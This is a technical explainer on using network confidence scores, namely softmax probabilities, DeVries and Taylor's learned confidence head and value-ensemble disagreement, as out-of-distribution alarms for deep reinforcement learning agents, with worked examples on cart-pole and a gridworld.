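# Limits of network confidence scores as out-of-distribution detectors for deep reinforcement learning agents

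## What a confidence score is and how an alarm is judged

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising, while a machine-learning system is in use, that its inputs no longer resemble the data it learned from. In deep reinforcement learning, the system is an agent, a program that acts step by step in an environment and chooses its actions using a neural network trained by trial and error. Training rewards the agent for doing well under the training conditions but does not teach it to report when those conditions change. A robot with a worn joint, for example, keeps issuing commands as if the joint were new. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) describes how learned agents outside their training environment are prone to unpredictable outputs and give no signal of uncertainty about their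 inputs.

An alarm would let something else take over, such as a human supervisor or a routine that parks the car at the roadside. One way to build the alarm is to treat a number from the agent's own network as a measure of confidence and sound the alarm when it drops. This is attractive because the network is already running. Experiments can test whether the number drops on unfamiliar inputs, but the results are easy to misread without clear definitions of an unfamiliar input and a good alarm.

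### An agent that balances a pole

The Farama Foundation's reference page *Cart Pole* describes a standard test problem in which a pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the agent keeps it upright by moving the cart along a track. The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or right. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each step earns a reward of 1. An episode is one run, which ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

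Write $s_t$ for the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action. A transition is the move from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ under $a_t$, and here the physics of the cart determines it. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is its rule for acting, which gives each action a probability in each state; with the pole leaning right, it might push right with probability 0.97. The return is the sum of rewards still to come, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

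$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The value function is the expected return from a state if the agent follows its policy. A Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state from which the pole stays up for another 500 steps has a value of about 99.3, and one from which the episode lasts only ten more steps has a value of about 9.6.

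Some methods train a network to estimate the Q-values, and the agent takes the action with the higher estimate. Others train a network to output the action probabilities directly. Both kinds of network produce an output for any four input numbers, including combinations absent from training.

### What counts as unfamiliar

Researchers define the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) differently. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) counts the state–action pairs that occurred in training as in-distribution and all others as OOD. This is easy to check on a grid with a few hundred squares. On the cart, where the state is four real numbers, almost no state recurs exactly, so being in-distribution has to mean something like being close to the training data. *Action-Conditioned Transition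 Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) calls a deployment OOD when any component of the loop between agent and environment departs from the training setup. The two definitions can classify the same situation differently. For example, a cart under altered gravity is OOD by the second definition, but it may pass through states that it visited thousands of times in training.

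A sensory anomaly changes what the agent observes but not how the environment works, while a dynamics anomaly changes how the environment responds to actions. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives examples for a self-driving car: nightfall is a sensory shift, and a change in tyre friction is a change in dynamics.

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, added both sensor faults and dynamics changes to the cart-and-pole problem. One of their sensor faults multiplies a reading by 3, so a pole leaning 2 degrees appears to lean 6. One of their dynamics changes moves gravity from 9.8 to a value between 9 and 11. The trained agent's average reward fell from 500 to about 424 with the sensor fault and to about 405 with the altered gravity. They deliberately kept the changes mild because a pole that falls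 at once is trivial to notice.

The distinction between changed observations and changed dynamics is less clear in practice. An agent with a faulty sensor reacts to false readings, so the cart's path changes even though the physics does not. If the motor malfunctions, the agent's observations are accurate and gravity is normal, but the same command now leads to a different next state. To the agent, this is equivalent to a change in dynamics. Danesh and Fern similarly simulate wind on the cart by altering the agent's actions.

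Researchers also disagree on terminology. Haider and colleagues reserve "OOD" for changes to the dynamics because they say classical methods already deal with sensor noise. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) call dynamics anomalies "semantic", a term adapted from work on image classifiers, and use "generalized" OOD detection to mean detecting both dynamics and sensor anomalies. Papers even describe the same benchmark differently. Haider and colleagues write that Danesh and Fern used only observation noise, but Danesh and Fern list four changes to the dynamics as well as four sensor faults.

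Haider and colleagues expect an alarm only for severe changes, meaning those that hurt the agent's performance, and they would count an alarm for a negligible change as a mistake. The physical size of a change is a poor guide to its severity. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, Gardille and Ahmad (2023) raised the acceleration of a simulated car by 10%, which was enough to make a trained braking agent sometimes hit the obstacle in front of it.

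### Reading confidence inside the agent or outside it

A network confidence score is a number computed from the agent's own network that is meant to be low on inputs unlike its training data. Three parts of the network can supply it:

- **An added output.** Designers can attach a learned confidence head, an extra output trained to say how far the main output deserves trust, as DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, did for image classifiers.
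- **The value estimates.** An agent can carry several estimates of each Q-value, and the spread among them then serves as a measure of uncertainty.
- **The action probabilities.** A policy that puts 0.97 on one action looks surer than one that splits evenly between left and right.

All of these are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that remains however much data one collects. Sedlmeier and colleagues explain the difference with cars on a highway. If someone records how far each car travels in a given time but not its speed, the distances will vary in a way that more records cannot explain, which is aleatoric uncertainty. If they also record speed but have only seen cars travelling at one speed, they will have epistemic uncertainty about faster cars, which more varied data would resolve. An alarm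 for unfamiliar conditions needs to track epistemic uncertainty, because a score that mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty would set it off in familiar states that happen to be noisy.

The usual shorthand, that epistemic uncertainty is the part more data would remove, hides a difficulty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that it is inconsistent with the standard measure, which splits the total uncertainty about an outcome $Y$ into two terms:

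$$H(Y \mid D) = H(Y \mid J, D) + I(J; Y \mid D)$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $J$ is an unknown fact that governs the outcome, $H$ is entropy (the amount of uncertainty), and $I$ is mutual information, or how much learning $J$ would reveal about $Y$. The $H$ term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the $I$ term is the epistemic part.

In Young's counterexample, $J$ is a hidden coin flip. Every training example comes from a region where the labels are unrelated coin flips, but the label to be predicted is in a second region, where every label equals $J$. Under the formula, all the uncertainty about that label is epistemic. One example from the second region would remove it, but a million more from the first would not reduce it. A cart trained at normal gravity is in a similar position, since more practice at normal gravity need not reveal how it behaves when gravity changes. If epistemic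 uncertainty is described as a lack of data, that therefore has to mean data from the region where the prediction is made. Young also shows that disagreement within an ensemble (several networks trained for the same task) can shrink to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays above zero, so disagreement is at best an estimate of that uncertainty.

The alternative to a network confidence score is a detector separate from the agent. Developers fit a second model to recordings of normal operation, without changing the agent. Haider and colleagues use a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and treat a large prediction error as a sign of trouble. Other detectors of this kind measure how far a new state lies from the recorded ones.

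An outside detector needs clean recordings and its own training run. A confidence score may require changes to the agent itself, and Gardille and Ahmad mention the need for a particular training procedure as one drawback of such scores. The agent's score can be ready before the agent acts, but a transition model cannot evaluate a step until the next state arrives.

Detectors of both kinds can have the same name. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for such detectors, includes one called "ensemble disagreement" that measures the variance among separately fitted predictive models. That detector's results are not direct evidence about disagreement among an agent's own value estimates.

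### From a score to an alarm

Let $S_t$ be the anomaly score at step $t$, which is high when something seems wrong. Confidence is low in that case, so its sign must be reversed to use it as an anomaly score. The detector raises an alarm whenever $S_t \ge h$, where $h$ is the threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of normal steps that set off an alarm (a false alarm), and the detection rate, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of anomalous steps that do. Lowering $h$ can raise either rate but never reduces one.

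Nobody knows in advance what an anomaly will look like, so the threshold is normally set from clean data alone. Sedlmeier and colleagues set it one standard deviation above the average uncertainty on the training data. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of normal steps would exceed this threshold, or about 80 steps in a full cart-and-pole episode. In their test suite, Mittag and colleagues use a high percentile of the clean scores for most detectors. For a transition-model ensemble, they use the largest score on held-out clean data, which is far more cautious about raising alarms.

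Because every threshold is a compromise, researchers usually start with AUROC, which does not require choosing one. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives a more intuitive interpretation of AUROC as the probability that a positive example, here an anomalous step, scores higher than a negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

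Suppose three normal steps score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three anomalous steps score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. That makes nine pairs to compare:

| | Normal 0.1 | Normal 0.3 | Normal 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous 0.4 | higher | higher | lower |
| Anomalous 0.7 | higher | higher | higher |
| Anomalous 0.9 | higher | higher | higher |

The anomalous step scores higher in eight pairs out of nine, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which suits confidence scores because their absolute values can be misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average confidence of 91%. Confidence still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits tended to receive even higher confidence.

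Nasvytis and colleagues object that a good ranking does not settle where to put the threshold. A stricter measure, which DeVries and Taylor list among the established ones, is the false-positive rate at 95% detection. This is the share of normal steps that set off the alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous steps. The example has only three anomalous steps, so catching 95% means catching all three. The threshold must then drop to 0.4, and the normal step at 0.6 sets off the alarm, which makes the false-positive rate one in three. Few people would keep a monitor with that many false alarms, even with an AUROC of 0.89.

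Neither measure accounts for how rare anomalies are. If 100 of 100,000 steps are anomalous, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate catches 95 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine. Many studies therefore also report AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots the share of alarms that are genuine against the detection rate.

Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of an anomaly and the first alarm. If gravity changes at step 166 and the alarm sounds at step 180, the delay is 14. When the alarm never sounds, Nasvytis and colleagues record the maximum episode length as the delay, so a long average delay can mean slow detection or none at all. A detector that is always in alarm has a delay of zero, so the delay means little without the false-alarm rate.

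### Steps that depend on one another

Much of the statistics behind these scores and thresholds assumes that data points are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The steps of an episode violate this assumption because the pole's angle at one step is close to its angle at the step before and, as Mittag and colleagues stress in their work on transitions, the agent's action helps produce the next state. Researchers make this assumption when they fit the uncertainty estimate, set and test the threshold, and design the anomaly.

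A thousand nearly identical steps carry less information than a thousand independent ones, so an estimate fitted as if the steps were independent may be too confident. To reduce the correlation between steps, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used experience replay, which stores past transitions and trains on a random selection of them. Replay weakens the dependence but does not remove it. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (2026) notes that stored transitions still depend on one another in time, while common analyses of deep Q-learning treat them as independent.

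If a threshold gives a false-positive rate of 1% per step and the steps are independent, a clean episode of 500 steps has less than a 1% chance of finishing without a false alarm. If the scores are correlated, false alarms tend to cluster, so many episodes may have none while a few have long bursts. The per-step rate alone is therefore not enough to predict how many clean episodes will contain a false alarm. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, addresses this by keeping only the highest score from each clean trajectory and setting the threshold from those maxima. The resulting bound on false alarms requires whole trajectories to be interchangeable, but not the steps within them. However, 100 recorded episodes of 500 steps then provide only 100 data points for setting the threshold, instead of 50,000.

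A score can drift upward late in an episode even when nothing is wrong, which can distort tests of the detector. Mittag and colleagues therefore compare step 300 of an anomalous episode with step 300 of a matching episode without an anomaly, a procedure known as matched-time evaluation.

Nasvytis and colleagues point out that the anomalies in earlier benchmarks were mostly noise drawn afresh at every step, or a fixed change such as different gravity. A smudge on a camera lens, by contrast, produces a run of readings that are all wrong in a related way, though each might look like an ordinary misreading. A per-step score is computed from one time step without memory of earlier ones, so it cannot detect that pattern.

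## A confidence output trained into an image classifier

The learned confidence head comes from image classification, where each picture in a standard training set is a separate example with a correct label. An agent balancing a pole learns from the steps of an episode, which are not separate examples and have no correct labels. The lack of labels is the harder problem because the head needs them to learn its confidence.

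### The softmax baseline

A classifier's last layer computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest of these probabilities as the confidence score. Because it needs no change to the network, it became the baseline for judging more elaborate scores. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the score separated familiar images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. It did less well when the unfamiliar data looked more like the training data. The AUROC was only 0.85 for a digit classifier tested against typeset letters, and 0.61, not much better than guessing, for a grammar tagger trained on newspaper text and tested against weblogs.

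The exponential in the softmax exaggerates the network's confidence. With two classes, a gap of 2 between the logits gives the leading class a probability of 0.88, and a gap of 4 gives it 0.98. When Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 network misclassified an image, it still gave the wrong class a probability of 80% on average. Inflated probabilities can still rank inputs correctly by confidence, but the same output has to both classify the image and indicate how far to trust the classification. DeVries and Taylor trained a separate output to estimate confidence.

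### Paying for a hint

The idea is modelled on a student who may ask for hints during a test but loses a few marks for each one. A sensible student asks only about the questions that look hard, so the number of hints shows how unsure the student was.

The confidence head branches off after the network's second-to-last layer, so it receives the same internal features as the class output. It produces a single number $c$ between 0 and 1. During training, the correct label $y$ (1 for the correct class, 0 for all others) is mixed into the prediction in proportion to the missing confidence:

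$$p'_i = c\,p_i + (1-c)\,y_i$$

At $c = 1$ the prediction stands as it is, and at $c = 0$ the correct answer replaces it. If $k$ is the correct class, the loss that training tries to reduce is

$$L = -\log p'_k - \lambda \log c$$

The first term penalizes a wrong answer after the hint. The second penalizes use of the hint, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty.

Take $\lambda = 0.5$ and an image whose correct class gets a probability of only 0.2. At $c = 0.9$ the adjusted probability is $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28$, which costs 1.273, and the hint costs another 0.053. At $c = 0.3$ the adjusted probability rises to 0.76. The hint is now much dearer, but the total is lower:

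| Probability of the correct class | Loss at $c = 0.9$ | Loss at $c = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.33 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

For the easy image in the second row, the low confidence buys almost nothing and costs six times as much. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the best value of $c$ for any probability $p$ of the correct class:

$$c^* = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-p)}\right)$$

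With $\lambda = 0.5$ this is about 0.42 for the hard image, and it reaches 1 as soon as $p$ exceeds two thirds. The class labels are enough to train the head, with no need to label images as certain or uncertain, because the head can lower the loss only by predicting from the features which images the network is likely to get wrong. After training there are no labels or hints, and a monitor compares $c$ with a threshold.

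### Budget, half-batches and the need for mistakes

The method tends to fail when applied naively, and DeVries and Taylor describe three corrections. The first keeps $c$ from drifting to 1 for every image as the classifier improves. They set a budget $\beta$ for the average hint penalty, $-\log c$. If the penalty exceeds the budget, $\lambda$ goes up and hints are penalized more heavily; if it falls below the budget, $\lambda$ goes down. Their main experiments used $\beta = 0.3$, which keeps the geometric mean of $c$ on the training images near 0.74. The absolute value of $c$ therefore depends partly on the budget, and a value of 0.74 does not mean a 74% chance of being right.

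The second correction is meant to keep the network from relying on hints instead of learning to classify. A hint weakens the classifier's training signal. For the hard image above, at $c = 0.3$, the slope of the loss with respect to $p$ is about a thirteenth of its value without a hint. The classifier would therefore learn least from the images it most needs to learn. DeVries and Taylor give hints on only half of each batch, the small group of images used for each weight update, so that the other half trains the classifier at full strength.

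The third is a supply of misclassified training images. A large network can learn to classify every training image correctly, which leaves the confidence head no errors to learn from. The budget still keeps the hint penalty above zero, so the head assigns low confidence to easy images. DeVries and Taylor cropped, flipped and partly masked the training images so that the network kept making errors.

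A toy problem in their paper suggests what the head learns. They trained a small network on two classes of points in a plane and added increasing amounts of noise. Confidence was low where the classes overlapped and high where only one class occurred. The overlap has plenty of data but unpredictable labels, so the low confidence there reflected aleatoric uncertainty, not epistemic.

### The results of 2018

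DeVries and Taylor trained three network designs on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They took the unfamiliar images from three other collections (TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN) and pooled them, so that a single threshold applied to all three. They treat familiar images as the positives, the reverse of the convention in anomaly detection. Their false-positive rate is therefore the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. The table gives averages over five training runs.

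| Training images | Network | Unfamiliar images passed: softmax | Unfamiliar images passed: head | AUROC: softmax | AUROC: head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | DenseNet | 12.2% | 4.2% | 0.973 | 0.989 |
| SVHN | WideResNet | 15.7% | 5.3% | 0.967 | 0.987 |
| SVHN | VGG13 | 14.2% | 4.3% | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 40.9% | 28.9% | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 36.1% | 23.3% | 0.929 | 0.957 |
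| CIFAR-10 | VGG13 | 41.6% | 19.2% | 0.939 | 0.971 |

The head performed better in every row. Adding it raised classification error by only about 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it slightly on SVHN. The head also beat ODIN, a stronger detector that rescales the logits and slightly adjusts each image before scoring it, in five of six comparisons. For those comparisons, DeVries and Taylor added a similar adjustment to their own method and chose its size using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection. A designer who does not know what unfamiliar inputs to expect would not have such images.

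The threshold can also be set without unfamiliar images, by using misclassified familiar images instead. For VGG13 on CIFAR-10, this raised the head's detection error (the average of the two error rates) only from 9.1% to 10.8%. This method still requires labels to identify which images the network misclassified.

The appendix reports that VGG13 trained on CIFAR-10 did worse with the confidence head than without it on images of pure random noise. With the head, 65.7% of uniform noise images and 84.1% of Gaussian noise images passed as familiar, compared with 20.7% and 31.1% for the softmax baseline. The same design trained on house numbers let through less than 1% of either kind. With DenseNet, also trained on CIFAR-10, the head reduced the share of uniform noise images that passed from 74.9% to 11.7%.

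### The head in later benchmarks

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested nearly 40 detection methods under the same rules, including this one, which they call ConfBranch. They distinguish near-OOD images, which resemble the training images in kind, from far-OOD images such as textures or digits. They dropped the resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet, both of which DeVries and Taylor had used, because visible artefacts made detection trivial. In the table, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K contain larger photographs in 200 and 1,000 classes, and the numbers are AUROC.

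| Training images | Near: softmax | Near: head | Far: softmax | Far: head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

So the head keeps its advantage on CIFAR-10, one of the two collections on which DeVries and Taylor developed the method, but mostly loses it elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images but a hundred classes, the head is clearly worse than the score that needs no training. Even on CIFAR-10, several other methods did better than the head.

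Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, measured how often a classifier is wrong on the images that remain after it refuses those with the lowest confidence, averaging the error rate over all possible thresholds. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the confidence head gave 0.52% and the softmax baseline 0.56%. The head did worse than the baseline on wildlife-camera photographs (9.6% against 6.2%) and on microscope images of tissue (3.4% against 1.0%). They also tested two other learned or specially trained confidence scores, and concluded that all three fail to generalise beyond the settings they were proposed for.

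Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, ranked 22 scores, including learned confidence outputs, on networks trained in several ways, including DeVries and Taylor's method. On convolutional networks, learned confidence outputs were among the best at spotting misclassified images from familiar classes, but other scores were better at detecting unfamiliar images. Scores based on the raw logits did best when those images were close to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the internal features did best when they were further away. This is roughly what one would expect, because the loss trains the confidence output to predict mistakes on familiar data, and detecting unfamiliar images is a by-product.

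### Why the by-product appears, and why nothing guarantees it

A confidence head can flag images unlike any it was trained on because it takes features as input rather than whole images. Familiar images that the network misclassifies often produce weak or contradictory features, such as half a wing and half a snout. An unfamiliar image may produce similar features, and the head then gives it a low confidence score too.

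But the loss contains no term for inputs outside the training set. Suppose the head reads a single feature $h$, which is about 4 for images the network gets right and about 1 for those it gets wrong, and that it has learned

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(h-2)}}$$

This gives 0.98 for the typical correct image and 0.12 for the typical mistake. An unfamiliar image with $h = 0.5$ gets 0.05 and is flagged. One with $h = 9$ is much further from anything in training, yet it gets 0.999999. Neither image affects how well the formula fits the training data. Something similar may explain VGG13's failure on noise, although DeVries and Taylor do not analyse the cause.

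In *DEUP*, Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) train a separate network to predict the main network's errors, and they argue that it must learn from errors on data the main network has not been trained on. Errors on the training set are too small, so a predictor fitted to them will generally underestimate epistemic uncertainty. They also found that, for networks that keep collecting new data, the input alone is not enough for reliable estimates. They therefore give their predictor extra information, such as an estimate of how densely the training data cover the region around the input. DeVries and Taylor's head receives only the features, but a head that also had this information could in principle detect the image at $h = 9$.

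### No correct label to offer

In reinforcement learning the method fails earlier, at the hint, because forming $p'$ and computing the loss require the correct action. Suppose the pole leans right and the agent's network estimates a return of 41 for pushing left and 43 for pushing right. The environment gives only a reward of 1, and would have given the same reward for the other push, so the reward doesn't identify the correct action. An agent that copies recorded expert actions does have a label for each state, but it is doing supervised learning, and $c$ would measure how predictable the expert is.

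Other learned confidence outputs for classifiers also require knowing the true class. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) leaves a trained classifier unchanged and fits a second network to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class, so the true class is still needed to train the second network. The softmax baseline does carry over directly to reinforcement learning, since many policies also end in a softmax.

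Something must therefore replace $y$. There are at least three candidates, and each would make the head measure a different quantity.

**Temporal-difference error.** After each step, the agent can compare its Q-value with a slightly better-informed estimate made one step later:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1}, a) - Q(s_t, a_t)$$

The first two terms form the target toward which Q-learning trains the network, so they are the nearest thing to a label. DeVries and Taylor expected their formula to work with most loss functions, and one can write down what it would become here. Mix the target into the Q-value in the proportion $1-c$ and use squared error, and the loss is $c^2\delta^2 - \lambda \log c$. Its minimum lies at

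$$c^* = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\sqrt{\lambda/2}}{|\delta|}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, an error of 2 gives a confidence of 0.25, and any error below 0.5 gives full confidence. The head would learn how closely successive value estimates agree. Random rewards or transitions would lower $c$ even in familiar states, so the aleatoric problem would remain.

Two estimates can also agree when both are badly wrong. Suppose a cart-and-pole agent's network estimates the return at 100 in every state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$, so the temporal-difference error is zero. Under normal gravity, 100 is a fair estimate for an agent that rarely drops the pole, and the head would have almost no errors to learn from. If gravity changed and the pole were ten steps from falling, the true return would be about 9.6, but the error would stay at zero until the final step.

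The network produces the target itself, so the hint can be wrong. *DisCor* (2020) treats this as a training problem. It estimates the error in each target and gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably inaccurate. Lahlou and colleagues trained this kind of error predictor on temporal-difference error in the cart-and-pole problem and used it to steer exploration, so the agent favored states with high predicted error. Neither work tests the error estimate as an out-of-distribution detector.

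The **return**, which is the total reward collected after a given step, can replace the target in the loss above. It is known once the episode ends and does not depend on the network's own estimates, so the head learns how far the value estimate tends to be from the real outcome. This would reveal the error of the agent that estimates 100 everywhere, provided that some training episodes went badly. A single return is noisy, however, because it reflects every chance event and exploratory action up to the end of the episode.

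*From Critic to Confidence* (2026) takes a shortcut for language models that predict quantities, reading the value estimate itself as confidence. The training method includes a critic, a network that estimates returns, and the reward falls as the prediction moves away from the known answer. The critic therefore learns to estimate how accurate the prediction will be, but only because the reward is computed from a known answer. In the cart-pole task, by contrast, a low value means that the pole is likely to fall soon. That situation can be familiar, and the critic can also mistakenly assign a high value to an unfamiliar one.

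**Task success.** The head could also learn from one binary label per episode, which records whether the agent succeeded. Trained with the usual loss for binary outcomes, $c$ would approach the probability of success from the current state under training conditions. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) explores this approach for agents built on language models, and notes that earlier work on training confidence dealt with single answers, not with whether an agent would eventually succeed at a long task. Some robot policies now learn a confidence output from outcomes in a similar way.

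Success is the substitute closest to what an operator wants to know, and it suits Haider and colleagues' focus on severe changes. Under Mittag and colleagues' broader definition of OOD, a head trained to predict success would miss every harmless change. The shortage of mistakes is also especially severe here. A well-trained cart-and-pole agent nearly always lasts 500 steps, and there is no obvious counterpart to cropping and masking images that would make it fail in instructive ways. All the steps of an episode also share one outcome, so the head gets only one independent outcome per episode to learn from.

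### A published head on a Q-network

Few published reinforcement learning agents have confidence heads, and there seems to be no direct test of DeVries and Taylor's hint mechanism as an OOD alarm for such an agent. In the closest work, *RAPID-RL*, Kosta, Anwar and colleagues (2021) used confidence outputs to save computation on small devices rather than to detect OOD inputs. They added side branches to a deep Q-network so that it could make easy decisions without running all its layers, and gave each branch a confidence output between 0 and 1. They name the lack of target action labels as one obstacle.

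They solved this by comparing the highest Q-value that each branch produces in a given state. A branch gets the training label 1 if its value exceeds 80% of the highest value from any branch, and 0 otherwise. During use, the agent acts on the first branch whose confidence exceeds 0.7. On four Atari games, this cut the number of operations to about a third while keeping at least 88% of the original network's score. On a simulated drone, it cut them to a quarter while keeping at least 91%.

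This label is sensible for saving computation, but it can miss unfamiliar conditions because it compares the branches' estimates with each other and not with the true value. If three branches estimate 90, 95 and 100 in a state whose true value is 10, all three get the label 1. If one branch wrongly estimates 100 and two others correctly estimate 60, only the wrong branch is labelled confident. The head learns to predict whether a shallow branch's estimate is close to the highest one, and Kosta and colleagues don't claim that it detects anything else.

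In early work on OOD detection for agents, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) instead estimated uncertainty directly on the value network, using ensembles and related techniques (*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The spread among several value estimates can be computed in any state without knowing which action was correct.

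## Disagreement among value estimates in small control tasks and games

A standard Q-network gives only one value for each action in a state. Measuring disagreement takes several estimates of the same Q-value, and the usual ways of getting them all change the network or its training before the agent starts to learn. Given $K$ estimates $q_1, \dots, q_K$ of $Q(s,a)$, the anomaly score is typically their variance:

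$$U(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} q_k^2 - \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} q_k\right)^2$$

Estimates of 40, 44, 41 and 43 have a variance of 2.5. Estimates of 20, 64, 31 and 53 have the same mean, 42, but a variance of 302.5.

### Ways to get several estimates

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training update, which reduces overfitting. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and pass the same state through the network many times. Each pass uses a different random subset of the units and gives a slightly different Q-value. Developers must add the dropout layers before training and choose the dropout rate, although a variant called concrete dropout learns a rate for each layer. DropConnect works the same way but switches off individual connections instead of whole units, which requires specially written layers.

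Bootstrapped heads are named after the statistical bootstrap, which resamples a data set at random, refits an estimate to each resample, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. In 2016 Ian Osband and colleagues adapted this method to Q-networks to help agents explore. Their network has several output layers, called heads, that share one set of hidden layers. A random mask determines which heads train on each transition. A single pass through the network gives an estimate from every head. Designers must choose the number of heads and the masking rule before training.

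In 2018 Osband and colleagues added random prior functions, which are networks with fixed random weights whose output is added to that of the trainable heads. In a full ensemble, developers instead train several complete networks from different random starting weights. No single network needs redesigning, but training and running the agent takes several times the resources. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names this as a potential drawback of such ensembles.

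### Why the spread should grow where data are scarce

The argument is easiest to follow for ensembles. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, derive what very wide value networks output after training. In the simplest case, each network trains on one transition that ends an episode, so the target is just the reward $r$. Let $x$ be the state and action in that transition, $x^*$ a new state and action, and $f_0$ the network's random output before training. After training, the output at the new input is

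$$f(x^*) = f_0(x^*) + w\,(r - f_0(x))$$

where $w$ measures how similar the two inputs are to the network. At the training input, $w = 1$, the random starting values cancel, and every network outputs $r$. At an input that the network treats as unrelated, $w = 0$ and each network keeps its random starting value. The networks therefore agree where they have data and disagree elsewhere.

The reward shifts every network's output by the same amount, $wr$, so it doesn't affect the spread. This also holds in Zanger and colleagues' general formula, where the variance depends on the states and actions in the data but not on the rewards. The formula also shows that an alarm could fail if a new input differs from the training data only in ways the network ignores, because $w$ is then close to 1 and the ensemble agrees.

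Prior functions make the starting disagreement explicit. Suppose three heads have priors that output 8, −5 and 1 in a familiar state whose value is 40. The adjustable parts learn to output 32, 45 and 39, so each sum is 40. In an unfamiliar state, the priors might output −3, 6 and 2. If the adjustable parts still output the same values, the sums are 29, 51 and 41, with a standard deviation of 9.

The argument is weaker for dropout. Where there are data, training pushes the versions of the network with different units dropped toward the same target, but units are still dropped at random on every pass. If a Q-value of 100 is the sum of 100 units contributing 1 each, and each unit has a 5% chance of being dropped with the rest scaled up to compensate, the standard deviation across passes is about 2.3 however much data the network has seen. Doubling each unit's contribution doubles both the Q-value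 and the spread. In this example, the spread reflects the size of the Q-value and not how familiar the state is.

Disagreement is also a noisier measure when it is computed from fewer estimates. In Zanger and colleagues' idealised setting, the variance computed from $K$ networks has a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is 100% for three networks, 47% for ten and 24% for 35. With ten networks, two equally unfamiliar states can easily get scores that differ by half.

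### The mirrored gridworld

In a 2019 experiment, Sedlmeier and colleagues trained agents to find a path on a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high. A wall with gaps separated the left half from the right. The agent started at a random position in the left half and had to reach a goal placed at random in the right half. It lost 1 point for each step and gained 100 for reaching the goal. For the test, the agent started on the right and the goal was on the left. They compared ordinary and concrete dropout, each using ten passes, against networks with ten bootstrapped heads, both with and without a prior.

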